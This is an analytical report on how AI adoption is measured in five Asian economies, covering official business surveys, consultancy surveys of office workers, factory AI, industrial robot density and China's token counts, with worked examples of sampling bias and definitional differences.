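| Japan | Communications ministry, August 2025 | 100 or more staff, random sample | IoT or AI systems for data | 27.3% | Its own earlier years; large firms abroad, roughly |
| Japan | Teikoku Databank, March 2026, from Kyodo News | All sizes | Generative AI | 34.5% | Between sizes of Japanese firm |
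| Japan | JIPDEC, January 2026 | 50 or more staff, online panel | AI at business level | 36% | None |
| Japan | Finance Ministry, December 2025 to January 2026 | Regular contacts of its bureaus | Any AI | 75% | None |
| South Korea | SME ministry, 2025, from Asia Business Daily | Small and medium-sized manufacturers | AI, probably in production only | 0.1% | None |
| South Korea | Chamber of commerce, November 2025, from Financial News | Over 500 manufacturers | AI | About 20% | None |
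| China | Official report, mid-2026 | Larger manufacturers | AI | Over 30% | None |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | No national rate | – |
| India | – | – | – | No national rate | – |

No two economies in the table have directly comparable rates. The closest match is in manufacturing, where the rate is 30.6% for Japanese firms with at least 100 employees, over 30% for larger Chinese firms and about 20% for the Korean firms in the chamber's survey. But the Japanese figure includes cameras, the Chinese one is almost a year newer, and the Korean one may include much smaller firms. Any of these differences could be large enough to change the order.

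## Surveys of executives and office workers

Several consultancies and software companies publish surveys of AI adoption in many countries, including China and India, which have no official adoption rate for all firms. Most claims that either country leads the world in AI come from these surveys. The respondents are mainly managers and office workers, often at large companies, so the rates are much higher than official ones.

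### How the surveys find their respondents

A consultancy typically buys its sample from a company that runs opt-in panels. The consultancy sets quotas, for example 1,000 office workers per country, a third of them senior leaders. The panel company invites its members, asks a few screening questions about their job and employer, and stops when each quota is full. Quotas fix the mix of job titles, but leaders who join panels may still differ from those who don't. The usual margin of error doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the sample were random.

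The screening questions can also exclude companies that don't use AI. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly survey by the accounting and consulting firm, covers only senior leaders "with direct knowledge of AI use in their organisation". A company that doesn't use AI is unlikely to have such a leader.

### Boston Consulting Group and India's 92%

India's reputation as the world leader comes in large part from a 2025 survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. BCG (2025) surveyed over 10,600 workers in 11 countries and found that 72% used AI regularly (at least several times a week). The Nation Thailand's *India tops global AI use as adoption surges across workforce* (2026) gives rates of 92% for India, 64% for the United States and 51% for Japan, and describes India as "number one in the world".

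The 11 countries didn't include China. BCG's regional edition, *Is Asia Pacific Leading the Way?* (2025), added Chinese and South Korean respondents in July 2025. It reports 87% for China, behind India and Indonesia, and 72% for South Korea.

BCG surveyed about 1,000 people each in China, India and Japan but only 250 in South Korea, all at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. About a third were leaders, a third were managers and a third were "frontline employees", which BCG uses to mean white-collar staff who don't manage anyone, rather than workers such as nurses or shop assistants.

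The equal thirds raise the rate, because senior people use AI more. In the 2025 global survey, 51% of frontline employees, 78% of managers and 85% of leaders were regular users. If a more typical office has 80% ordinary staff, 15% managers and 5% leaders, the same answers give a much lower total:

Equal thirds: (51% + 78% + 85%) ÷ 3 = 71%

More typical office: 0.80 × 51% + 0.15 × 78% + 0.05 × 85% = 57%

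These quotas don't explain India's lead, though. BCG's *Strategy Matters More Than Tools* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people in 14 markets, puts AI use among staff who don't manage anyone at 95% in India and 62% in the United States. Office workers at large Indian companies may well use AI more often than their American counterparts, but they are a small part of India's workforce, where more than two in five people work in farming. The 2026 edition doesn't cover China, South Korea or Taiwan, so it can't show whether India is ahead of them.

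BCG's regional average also depends partly on its quotas for each market. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Asia Pacific Tops as World Leader in Workplace AI Integration* (2025) bases its headline on BCG's rate of 78% for the region, against 72% globally. The 78% matches the result of pooling all respondents, which gives Japan four times the weight of South Korea because BCG surveyed four times as many people there. Weighting the nine markets equally would give 80%. Neither average accounts for the number of workers in each country.

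### KPMG and AI agents

KPMG asks about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. In its survey for the third quarter of 2026, 81% of Chinese companies had deployed agents in their technology or IT functions, compared with 69% globally, according to Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026).

The Chinese sample is probably small. KPMG surveyed 2,145 leaders in the second quarter, but only 521 of them were in its six main Asia-Pacific markets, an average of 87 each, according to its *Asia Pacific companies are balancing AI ambition with ROI realities* (2026). Even in a random sample of 87, a result of 81% would have a margin of error of about eight points, which is not much smaller than the 12-point gap.

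KPMG also counted Hong Kong and Taiwan as part of China in the second quarter, so its figures can't supply the missing rate for Taiwan.

Company size complicates comparisons with the United States because KPMG required companies there to have at least $1 billion in revenue, but only $50 million elsewhere. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, compared with 22% at smaller ones. KPMG's higher threshold therefore probably raises the US results, and a Chinese lead would be larger if the thresholds matched.

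A more serious doubt is whether the 81% is a share of all the Chinese companies in the survey. KPMG's American survey for the third quarter of 2025 covered 130 leaders, and 42% of their organisations had deployed agents, as Lichtenberg (2025), in *From ‘fear factor’ to ‘cognitive fatigue’*, reported. Yet PEX Network's *AI agent adoption surges as businesses gain confidence in technology* gives a rate of 95% for technology departments in the same survey. Both can't be shares of all organisations, because any organisation whose technology department uses agents has deployed agents. The 95% was most likely a share of the organisations that already had them, which would make it about 40% of the total:

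42% × 95% = 40%

If KPMG calculated the 2026 figures the same way, 81% would mean that four in five Chinese companies with agents use them in IT, but it wouldn't show how many Chinese companies have agents. Xinhua presents the figure as a share of all the Chinese enterprises surveyed, which may be right, but the older American figures are a reason to be careful.

IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a much lower figure from McKinsey's survey, in which 12% of respondents were at organisations scaling agents in IT. "Scaling" is a stricter test than having deployed any agents, so this doesn't contradict KPMG, but it suggests that many of the deployments are small. McKinsey's 1,719 responses came from 97 countries, an average of 18 each, which is far too few to rank countries.

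KPMG's quarterly results can also change by amounts that are hard to believe. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the rate of employee resistance to agents rose from 5% to 20% in the United States, while the global rate fell slightly. A change in who answered the survey seems at least as likely an explanation as a change in American workers' attitudes.

### Near-universal use in China

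The highest Chinese figure comes from a late 2026 survey by the recruitment site Zhaopin, with Peking University, the University of Hong Kong and other institutions. It found that 97.5% of professionals used AI tools at least once a week, up 19.3 percentage points from 2025, and 47.8% used them daily. The tools included chatbots, agents and companies' internal AI systems. Neither Xinhua nor 证券时报's *专家解读职场人机协作新阶段* (2026), a longer account of the findings, gives the number of respondents or explains how Zhaopin found them.

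Zhaopin's 97.5% rate can't apply to Chinese workers in general. China has roughly 730 million workers, and 97.5% of them would be about 710 million, close to the official count of all AI users in mid-2026, which also includes students and pensioners. If Zhaopin surveyed people who use its site, they were probably younger and more likely to work in offices than most Chinese workers.

Nearly 95% of companies surveyed by 51job, another recruitment firm, used AI to some degree, according to 澎湃新闻's *前程无忧：近九成五企业已引入AI，超半数拟增加AI投入，近三成尚无法判断应用效果* (2026). That figure includes companies where only a few employees were trying AI on their own initiative, which was the case at 47.61% of small and medium-sized companies and 24.73% of large ones. 观点新媒体's *前程无忧调查：近95%企业开启AI应用 仅31.13%深度应用* (2026) gives the share of companies using AI deeply as 31.13%.

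Claims of a large Chinese lead date back to at least 2024. *Over 80% of China's businesses already use generative AI* (Gordon, 2024) reported on a survey by the American software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes. Over 80% of Chinese business leaders said they were using generative AI in their operations, compared with 65% in the United States and 54% globally. The headline refers to China's businesses, but the survey covered business leaders. CNNIC's rate for the whole population was 17.7% that December. Business rates can be higher than population rates because one user can make a whole business an adopter, but SAS's respondents were still almost certainly well ahead of the typical Chinese business.

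### How large the bias can be

An OECD survey allows a rough estimate of the bias. Inc. Arabia's *A New OECD Report Finds AI Adoption Rising Among SMEs* describes the online survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, including Japan and the United States, in late 2025 and early 2026. Of these firms, 61% used at least one application with AI in it. In official surveys in OECD countries, the 2025 rate was 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones.

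If 85% of the firms in these two groups are small, the combined official rate is about 19%. The online survey's rate is more than three times as high.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the OECD found the firms. It reached them through online platforms, so small firms that take bookings by phone and keep accounts on paper had little chance of taking part. The OECD acknowledges that the firms it surveyed were more digitally advanced than small firms in general.

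The two figures also measure somewhat different things. Among the AI users in the online survey, 76% were "novices" that relied on basic tools for isolated tasks, and official forms may miss some of that use. The OECD's official average rose by 6.0 points in 2025, so the online survey's later date might account for only three to five points of the 42-point gap.

It is tempting to correct the Chinese and Indian figures by dividing them by the same factor:

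61% ÷ 19% = 3.2

This would lower India's 92% to 29%, but another reasonable method, which adjusts the odds (the number of users for every non-user), gives 63%. The odds are 1.56 in the online survey (61 ÷ 39) and 0.23 in the official data (19 ÷ 81), so they are 6.7 times as high in the online survey. Dividing India's odds of 11.5 (92 ÷ 8) by 6.7 gives 1.7 users for every non-user, or 63%.

| Country | BCG's 2025 rate | Rate divided by 3.2 | Odds divided by 6.7 |
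|---|---|---|---|
| India | 92% | 29% | 63% |
| China | 87% | 27% | 50% |
| United States | 64% | 20% | 21% |
| Japan | 51% | 16% | 13% |

The two methods agree for the United States, and 20% is a plausible share for regular use. About 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, and some of them would have used it less than several times a week. The methods differ by 34 points for India. The choice of formula affects the correction more as a rate approaches 100%.

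The bias differs between countries, a larger problem that neither formula addresses. The OECD's factor comes from small firms, mostly in rich countries, while BCG surveyed individuals at large companies. BCG's sample represents a much larger share of the workforce in the United States than in India, where most people work on farms, for themselves or in tiny businesses. The correct factor for India is therefore probably larger than the American one, but nobody can calculate it without a representative survey of Indian workers.

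### Internet access, answering habits and pressure

As with S&P Global's figure for India, lack of internet access explains little of the distortion. Microsoft's adjustment for internet access implies that about 71% of Indians were online in 2025. If 92% of them used AI, the national rate would still be 65%, far above Microsoft's 17.6%. Much of the remaining distortion in BCG's figure must come from surveying only people with office jobs at large companies.

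People's habits in answering surveys may also differ by country, for example in how readily they agree or avoid strong statements. This probably affects questions about feelings more than BCG's question about how often people use AI. BCG found that 70% of Chinese respondents but 46% of Japanese ones named optimism among their main feelings about AI, and the gap could reflect these habits as well as a difference in how people feel.

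Indian respondents also reported using generative AI for more kinds of task, an average of 4.5 of the seven on BCG's list, compared with 3.0 in Japan. They may use it more widely or may be readier to say yes, and the survey can't separate the two. Software records are a useful check because they don't depend on how people answer questions. In Microsoft's data Japan is still behind the United States, so answering habits can't be the whole reason for Japan's low survey results. India, however, is well ahead of the United States in the survey results but well behind it in Microsoft's data.

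Some respondents may exaggerate their use of AI because they feel they ought to be using it. *AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器* (庄家炽, 2026) discusses a survey by the Chinese technology company Tencent and Fudan University. Of 6,691 people who took part in both rounds, 62.0% worried about losing out to someone better at using AI, and 74.2% thought learning to use it would make them more competitive at work. This is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't show that anyone answered falsely. But people with those worries have a reason to report weekly use when they use AI only now and then, perhaps especially in a survey run by a recruitment site.

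Managers may not want to report that little is happening with AI when their chief executive treats it as a strategic priority. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 75% of leaders said their chief executive actively did so. Senior people are also more enthusiastic about AI. Columbia Business School's *Employee Centricity in an AI World*, a 2025 survey of about 1,400 people carried out with BCG, found positive emotions about AI among 96% of executives, compared with 63% of staff who managed nobody. A survey with a large quota of leaders therefore relies heavily on the people most inclined to give a favourable account.

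Workers may also feel pressure to hide their AI use. BCG found that 58% of respondents in Asia-Pacific would use AI tools even without their company's support, and if that breaks a workplace rule, they have a reason not to admit it. Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to overstate or understate use, but can't remove it.

### What the sponsors sell

Almost every sponsor of these surveys sells something related to AI. BCG and KPMG advise companies on adopting it, and KPMG's report includes a page on how the firm can help. SAS sells AI software. Zhaopin sells automated video interviews and an AI recruiting assistant that screens CVs, according to *起底智联招聘AI版图* (龚进辉, 2026). The Nation Thailand says BCG produced its report jointly with the software company Adobe, and the same article praises Adobe Acrobat for saving time.

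Sponsors are more likely to influence whom a survey covers, what counts as use and which number goes in the headline than to invent results. A consultancy can also use almost any result to sell its services. Nipun Kalra, who leads BCG's technology arm in India, told Entrepreneur Asia Pacific that the country's rate signalled "readiness for the next phase of transformation", and called the 2026 results "a foundation, not a ceiling" in Communications Today. BCG could equally have presented a low rate as a reason to hire consultants. The commercial interest is therefore a reason to expect rates that are too high everywhere, but it gives BCG no obvious motive to favour India over Japan.

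Survey sponsors also publish unflattering findings. PwC's *Global AI Performance Study China Report* (2026) found that employees at Chinese companies were more cautious about acting on AI's conclusions than those at leading companies elsewhere.

### Why the surveys are still useful

These surveys ask the same questions in every country, unlike the five economies' official business surveys, so some of the bias cancels out in comparisons. More of it cancels out between countries with similar workforces, such as Japan, South Korea and the United States, and the least when any of them is compared with India.

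The surveys also come out quickly. KPMG finished its second-quarter fieldwork on 25 May 2026 and published the results in June, much sooner than official business statistics usually appear. For a technology as new as AI agents, consultancies' surveys may be the only international figures available for some time.

A result from one of these surveys is more convincing if it also appears in data collected in a different way. Japan's deficit passes this test fairly well:

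| Measure | Japan | United States | Japan as a share of the US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers using AI several times a week, BCG, 2025 | 51% | 64% | 80% |
| People who have ever used generative AI, Japanese communications ministry | 58.8% | 75.6% | 78% |
| Respondents whose company has a policy of using generative AI, same ministry | 68.9% | 82.8% | 83% |
| Working-age people using generative AI, Microsoft, second quarter of 2026 | 24.7% | 33.0% | 75% |

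The levels differ more than twofold across the three survey results and Microsoft's estimate, but Japan's rate is always between 75% and 83% of the US rate. The survey results could share a bias, but Microsoft's estimate comes from software records. India's lead over the United States does not hold across sources, since its rate was 144% of the US rate in BCG's 2025 survey but only 56% in Microsoft's estimates for early 2026.

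BCG's 2026 edition is an exception to the Japanese pattern. Among office staff who don't manage anyone, Japan was ahead of the United States, which tied for last with France and Italy. BCG surveyed an average of only 289 such staff per market, so a gap of less than about eight points could be due to chance. But part of the change may be real, because Microsoft's estimates also show Japan catching up, from 63% of the American rate in the first half of 2025 to 75% a year later.

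## AI and robots in factories

Surveys of executives and office workers miss much of the AI in factories, because a system that inspects parts or adjusts a furnace has no user in the ordinary sense. This matters most for China, because claims that it leads in AI often rest on its factories and its huge number of robots.

### From a photograph to a decision

A hypothetical factory makes 10,000 metal phone casings a day, of which 100 are scratched. At the end of the line, a camera photographs each casing under a low-angled lamp, which makes scratches show up as thin bright lines. A computer beside the line runs a small model that engineers trained on thousands of pictures of good and scratched casings. The model gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a scratch is more likely.

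The factory still has to decide how high a score is too high. Suppose that with a threshold of 0.5 the system catches 95 of the 100 scratched casings and wrongly rejects 99 good ones. With a threshold of 0.2, it catches 99 scratched casings but wrongly rejects 495 good ones. If each scratched casing that reaches a customer costs the factory 200 yuan, and rechecking a good one by hand costs 5 yuan, the daily costs are:

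Threshold of 0.5: 5 × 200 + 99 × 5 = 1,495 yuan

Threshold of 0.2: 1 × 200 + 495 × 5 = 2,675 yuan

The factory should choose 0.5. If a missed scratch cost 1,000 yuan instead, the total would be 5,495 yuan at 0.5 and 3,475 yuan at 0.2, so 0.2 would be better.

When a score passes the threshold, a controller triggers a small arm that pushes the casing into a reject tray. The controller and the arm follow fixed rules and contain no AI. The system also records which machine cut each casing. If one machine's rejects climb from 1% to 4% within an hour, the software can warn a technician to change the cutting tool or, in a more automated plant, slow the machine down.

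Software that takes this last step without waiting for a person is close to what the industry calls an industrial agent. Siemens's *2025 工业智能体应用现状与趋势展望报告* (2025), which covers such agents in China, defines them as systems that use sensor data to control and optimise equipment, processes or logistics on their own.

The AI on the hypothetical production line makes 10,000 decisions a day, but a count of chatbot users would miss all of them because nobody opens a chatbot. The technician sees only a warning light and may not know that AI is involved. A business survey could detect the system, but it would count the company once whether it had one such camera or 500. An engineer in the same plant who asks Doubao to translate a manual would count as an AI user, even though nothing on the line has changed.

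Chatbots and inspection cameras also use different kinds of model. According to Siemens, large language models have been most useful in design and maintenance. They perform poorly in production, where the data are irregular and unlike the text they were trained on. Small models trained for a single task were already checking quality and predicting breakdowns before chatbots became popular.

### The jump from 9.6% to 47.5%

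The figure most often cited for a Chinese lead is the share of Chinese industrial firms using AI, which reportedly rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. China Innovation Watch traces the figure to the market research firm IDC, and notes that China's planning commission cited it on 29 August 2025 and that CNNIC later reproduced it. Neither state body provides independent evidence for it.

Ma (2025) reported the figure in *AI powering China's industrial evolution*, published in China Daily on 18 August, before the commission used it. IDC must have finished collecting its data by then, so "2025" covers at most the first seven and a half months of the year. China Innovation Watch nevertheless presents the increase as being for the whole of 2025.

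Ma also defines the 47.5% more narrowly than most later accounts do, as the share of industrial firms deploying "large models and intelligent agents", not AI in general. A company with 500 inspection cameras but no large model would not count as a user, while one with a chatbot in its purchasing department could. This definition helps explain why the 2024 rate was so low. It also makes a sharp rise more plausible, because DeepSeek's free model had just given companies a cheap system to run on their own servers.

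Neither account reports how many firms IDC surveyed, how it chose them, what counted as "deploying" a model, or whether the same firms answered in both years. If IDC surveyed a few hundred large companies, as market researchers often do, the result could be right for those companies but far too high for Chinese industry as a whole.

The adoption rate depends heavily on which firms are sampled, as applying it to the whole country shows. China's regular industrial statistics cover roughly half a million firms, those with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million). If 47.5% of them had deployed large models or agents, that would be almost 240,000 firms. IDC expects Chinese industrial firms to spend nearly 90 billion yuan on AI in 2028, after growth of 38% a year. If that growth rate applies from 2025, they spent about 34 billion yuan that year, or some 140,000 yuan (about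 $20,000) for each of the 240,000 firms. That might pay for a trial or an office chatbot, but not for rebuilding a production line around AI.

According to Ma, the share of firms in IDC's data using these systems in several areas of their operations rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Among adopters alone, the share rose from less than a fifth to about three quarters. Connecting AI to a factory's machines and software usually takes months, so many of these uses were probably simple ones, such as searching documents or drafting reports.

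The research group 至顶智库 (Zhiding) surveyed managers at 200 Chinese manufacturers for the Siemens report that same year and found much less.

| | IDC, 2025, from Ma | Zhiding, 2025, from Siemens |
|---|---|---|
| Technology counted | Large models and agents | Industrial agents |
| Firms surveyed | Not given | 200 manufacturers |
| Any deployment | 47.5% | 32% |
| Deployment in several areas | 35% | 8% |

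Three-quarters of Zhiding's 32% had deployed agents in only a few areas. Another 25% of the manufacturers were planning to use agents, and the remaining 43% neither used them nor planned to. The different definitions could explain the gap between 47.5% and 32%, since IDC also counts large models that aren't part of an agent. They explain the gap between 35% and 8% less convincingly. Chance can't explain that gap, because the margin of error on the 8% would be only about four points in a random sample of 200.

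Zhiding's figures are probably too high for Chinese manufacturing as a whole. Large companies made up 39% of its sample and tiny ones only 7%, although China has more tiny manufacturers than large ones. Siemens also sells industrial software and AI agents, so it may benefit from publishing a high number.

The official report from mid-2026 casts more doubt on the 47.5%. It said that over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI, apparently of any kind, a year after IDC's figure. If nearly half of these firms already had large models or agents in 2025, at least half should have had some form of AI in 2026. Industrial firms also include mines and power companies, but there are too few of them to explain the gap. IDC most likely surveyed more advanced firms or applied a looser test.

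IDC's figure also describes companies rather than production lines. China Innovation Watch gives the split by function as 33% in research and design, 32% in management and operations, and 24% in production. It doesn't specify whether these are shares of firms or of deployments, but shares of firms would fit the rest of the data. If 12.5% of firms used AI in one area and 35% in two or three, the shares should add up to between 82.5% and 117.5%, and they add up to 89%. If they are shares of firms, about a quarter of the surveyed firms used large models or agents in production.

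The 47.5% can't be fairly compared with McKinsey's 2025 global survey, because McKinsey's respondents come from every industry and the definitions don't match. China Innovation Watch compares it with the 23% of organisations in that survey that were scaling AI agents, and concludes that Chinese industry is moving from trials to production materially faster than companies elsewhere. But deploying any large model is a much easier test than scaling agents. Comparing the 47.5% instead with the 88% of organisations that used AI in at least one function would put China far behind.

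IDC's data are reasonable evidence that many sizeable Chinese industrial firms began using large models in the first half of 2025. The data don't give a national adoption rate, and they can't show that China leads any other country, because there is no matching figure for South Korean, Japanese or American factories. For larger Chinese manufacturers, about a third is a safer estimate of the share using these models than nearly half.

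### Shares of applications and digital upgrades

Data from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, relate more directly to production. In *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, Zhu (2026) reports that manufacturing's share of AI applications rose from 19.9% in 2024 to 25.9% in 2025. Zhu compares this share with those for research and marketing, so "manufacturing" here seems to mean the production stage rather than the manufacturing sector.

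This is a share of applications and can't be read as an adoption rate. Suppose researchers list 1,000 AI applications in 2024, of which 199 are in production. If companies then dropped 232 applications in other areas and added none in production, production's share would rise to 25.9%:

199 ÷ 768 = 25.9%

In that case, no factory would have adopted anything. If the total instead doubled to 2,000, 25.9% would mean 518 applications in production, 2.6 times as many as before. Since AI use in China was growing fast, the second case is closer to the truth, but the share alone doesn't show how many factories were involved.

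The CAICT data are more useful for comparing parts of a business. Zhu reports more AI use in research and marketing than in production. IDC's split also puts production below research and management. European firms that use AI also use it more often in marketing than in production. Chinese industry may be further along than European industry, but it appears to have started in the same parts of the business.

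In *工业智能创新发展报告（2026 年）* (2026), CAICT expects systems that combine AI models, agents and digital twins (detailed simulations of a plant) to take shape over the next three to five years. It doesn't say that China already has self-running factories.

A much higher CAICT figure measures digital upgrades, which don't necessarily involve AI. Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026) reports that 89.6% of major industrial firms had made such upgrades by December 2025, and 94.4% in the car industry. An upgrade can be software that tracks orders or a sensor that reports a machine's temperature. Among South Korea's smaller manufacturers, "smart factories" were common in 2025 but AI was very rare.

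The upgrades do matter for later work, because the invented casing line can't trace scratches to a particular machine unless the factory already records which machine made each part. Even then, the records may not be usable. An AI manager at a Chinese equipment maker told Zhiding that machines from different periods and suppliers follow different standards, which keeps their data separate.

### China's model factories

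China's industry ministry also selects factories as examples for others. China Innovation Watch reports that these sites used AI in more than 70% of business scenarios, meaning distinct tasks such as scheduling or inspection, in 2025. The programme had deployed over 6,000 specialised industrial models, and more than 1,700 pieces of smart manufacturing equipment and software had reached production scale.

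China Innovation Watch treats the programme as proof of the rise in IDC's data. The programme shows that some Chinese factories use AI very widely, but the ministry picked them because they were advanced, so the 70% can't be applied to other factories. The 70% is also a share of tasks inside a factory rather than a share of factories. Even if each of the 6,000 models belonged to a different company, only about 1% of China's half a million larger industrial firms would have one.

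Robotics attracted 38.2% of Chinese venture capital for AI in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. This funding for suppliers reflects what investors expect factories to buy, which may be quite different from what factories have bought.

The robot maker UBTECH is an example of how the state supports these suppliers. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, a summary of a working paper by Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, reports that the city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan to bring UBTECH's robots into the local car industry. The plant reportedly built its first Walker S2, a humanoid robot, in June 2025 and its thousandth in December. Those 1,000 robots equal only 0.3% of the industrial robots that Chinese factories installed that year. Chen and Rithmire also note that AI deployment remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai, while much of China's manufacturing is elsewhere.

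### Robots in the five economies

Robots are far easier to count than AI systems. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, collects figures from robot makers and national associations. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. The United States installed almost 38,500 that year, overtaking Japan as the second-largest market.

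Dividing the number of robots by the number of workers gives a different ranking. The IFR's robot density is:

robot density = robots in operation ÷ manufacturing workers × 10,000

South Korea had 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, the highest density in the world, according to IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. Japan had 446, the United States 307, Taiwan 302 and China 166. The list leaves out India, but NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, puts its density at 5 to 7. That looks about right, because IFR's *India rises to sixth in global factory robot installations* counts 52,570 robots in India in 2024, or about 8 per 10,000 workers if some 65 million Indians work in manufacturing.

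The table combines these figures with the number of robots in operation from *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's yearbook (Müller, 2025). The last column is installations in 2025 divided by the number of workers implied by the 2024 robot density.

| Economy | Robots installed, 2025 | Robots in operation, 2024 | Robots per 10,000 workers, 2024 | Installed in 2025 per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
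| South Korea | 30,000 | 392,000 | 1,220 | 93 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 451,000 | 446 | 36 |
| United States | 38,500 | 392,000 | 307 | 30 |
| Taiwan | – | – | 302 | – |
| China | 354,000 | 2,027,000 | 166 | 29 |
| India | 10,500 | 53,000 | 5–7 | 1–2 |

China installed nine times as many robots as the United States in 2025, but about the same number per worker. Many of the American robots replaced old ones, while most of the Chinese robots were additions, so China's robot density grew by 17% in 2024, compared with 4% in North America. If those rates continued and the United States grew at the North American rate, China would match US robot density in a little over five years.

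South Korea is so far ahead in robot density that errors in the data are unlikely to change its rank. It kept first place in the newest ranking, IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026), published in November. Much of the lead comes from its big employers, because electronics and car makers buy the most industrial robots in the country.

### How China fell from third to 22nd

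The IFR has published two very different figures for China's robot density in the same year. In September 2025, Müller's yearbook gave 567, the third-highest in the world and well ahead of Japan and the United States. In April 2026, the IFR published a figure of 166, which ranked China 22nd.

The change came from the number of workers. The IFR switched to updated data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, and dividing China's 2.03 million robots by each density shows how much difference this made:

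2.03 million ÷ 567 × 10,000 = 36 million workers

2.03 million ÷ 166 × 10,000 = 122 million workers

Thirty-six million workers is implausibly low for the country that makes more goods than any other, so the older data probably left out many workers at private and rural factories. The revision also lowered the world average robot density from 177 to 132. Articles that rank China third for robot density use the old figure. The new one puts China behind the United States and Japan instead of ahead of them.

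Some factories can still be far more advanced than the national average. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics makers installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, together more than 70% of the total. A Chinese electric-car plant may well have as many robots per worker as a Korean one, while a nearby clothing workshop has none.

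### Why most robots are not evidence of AI

Most industrial robots only repeat a programmed movement, so if a car door arrives five centimetres out of place, a typical welding robot will weld the wrong spot or stop. A robot with a camera and a trained model can locate the door first and adjust its path. The IFR counts each of these as one robot in its data.

The market for AI-equipped industrial robots is still small, even in China. IDC, which defines them as robots that use AI to sense their surroundings and adjust what they do, estimates that Chinese sales came to about 5.74 billion yuan in 2025. Of that, 3.62 billion yuan was for systems built on ordinary industrial robots rather than humanoids or other new designs. If each robot cost 100,000 yuan, a low price for one with cameras and AI software, that would buy about 36,000 robots, or a tenth of the 354,000 installed. At a higher price,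 the share would be smaller.

Technical problems limit how quickly that share can grow. *Physical AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that robots working in changing surroundings need mature software, hardware and data that don't yet exist at scale. Developers have no collection of tactile data, such as how a slippery part feels when gripped, comparable to the billions of pages of text that a language model can learn from.

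European data also show that robot use and AI use are only weakly connected. Germany has the third-highest robot density in the world, but only 2% of German firms in Eurostat's 2025 survey used AI to move machines. That figure covers services as well as manufacturing, so the rate for factories is probably higher.

Robot installations and AI use don't rise and fall together either. South Korean factories have installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019. Installations there fell by 1% in 2025, while generative AI use in the country grew rapidly. Japanese installations fell by 19% in 2025, while the share of larger firms with AI or networked devices rose by about half. A car maker buys robots when it builds or refits a plant, so installations depend heavily on investment in a few industries.

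The IFR's robot counts can also miss AI completely. They would not include the invented casing line, which uses a simple pusher instead of an industrial robot to remove rejects. They would also leave out a real system built by the Chinese metals contractor 中国十五冶 and Siemens, an agent that continually adjusts the settings of a smelting process. Siemens says the agent made the product more consistent.

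### Factory AI in the other four economies

Robot density is a poor guide to AI use in factories, most clearly in South Korea. The country has the most robots per worker in the world, but AI was almost absent from its small manufacturers in the SME ministry's 2025 survey. Large firms such as Samsung and Hyundai probably account for much of the difference, because they own many of the robots and the survey excludes them. The chamber of commerce's figure of roughly 20% covers manufacturers more broadly, but it isn't broken down by type of use, so it doesn't show how much of that AI is on the production line.

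Japan has the most direct evidence on production, though the sample is poor. About 30% of the manufacturers that its Finance Ministry interviewed around the end of 2025 used AI in production or quality control. IDC's data suggest a lower share for China, 24%, across a broader group that includes mines and power companies. The difference does not establish that Japan is ahead, because the ministry interviewed unusually well-organised firms and counted all AI, while IDC counted only large models and agents. But it shows how easily the choice of sample can reverse China's supposed lead.

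Robot density is the only directly comparable factory figure for Taiwan, and it is almost the same as in the United States. Müller reports that robot installations in Taiwan rose by 32.5% in 2024, during the boom in chips and servers. Even a national firm-weighted rate would be less informative in Taiwan than elsewhere, because a few chip makers produce so much of its output.

India's use of factory robots is growing quickly from a very low base. Robot installations rose by 15% in 2025 and by an average of 27% a year from 2020, and the car industry is the largest customer. India has about 250,000 registered factories and 52,570 robots, so nearly four in five factories would have no robots even if none had more than one. The real share must be higher, since a car plant can have hundreds. Müller notes that only a small share of companies worldwide use robots, and that many smaller firms lack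 the engineering skills to install them.

A small Indian factory could adopt AI without buying a robot. A camera and a small inspection model cost much less than a robotic welding line, and a worker with a phone can ask a chatbot why a machine has stopped. India's low robot density is therefore good evidence that its factories are less automated than those of the other four economies, but it doesn't measure how many Indian factories use AI.

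## How heavily AI is used and what firms gain from it

Two economies can have the same adoption rate but use very different amounts of AI. Suppose each has 1,000 firms, of which 300 use AI, an adoption rate of 30%. In the first economy, every adopter processes a million tokens a month (tokens are small pieces of text or data that a language model reads or writes). In the second, 290 adopters do the same, but the other ten are software companies that process a billion each. The second economy uses about 34 times as much AI as the first.

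Actual AI use is also uneven across firms. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported that nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. A business survey would count each of them once, the same as a small business that drafts one advert a month with a chatbot.

Measures of how heavily AI is used include token counts, spending on AI, and the share of firms that have moved from trials to routine use. China has by far the most published data on all three, but much of it is hard to interpret.

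### China's token counts

China's daily token use grew from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of the year, and reached 140 trillion in March 2026. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) attributes these figures to Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration. A deputy head of the statistics bureau gave the same March figure, according to TechNode.

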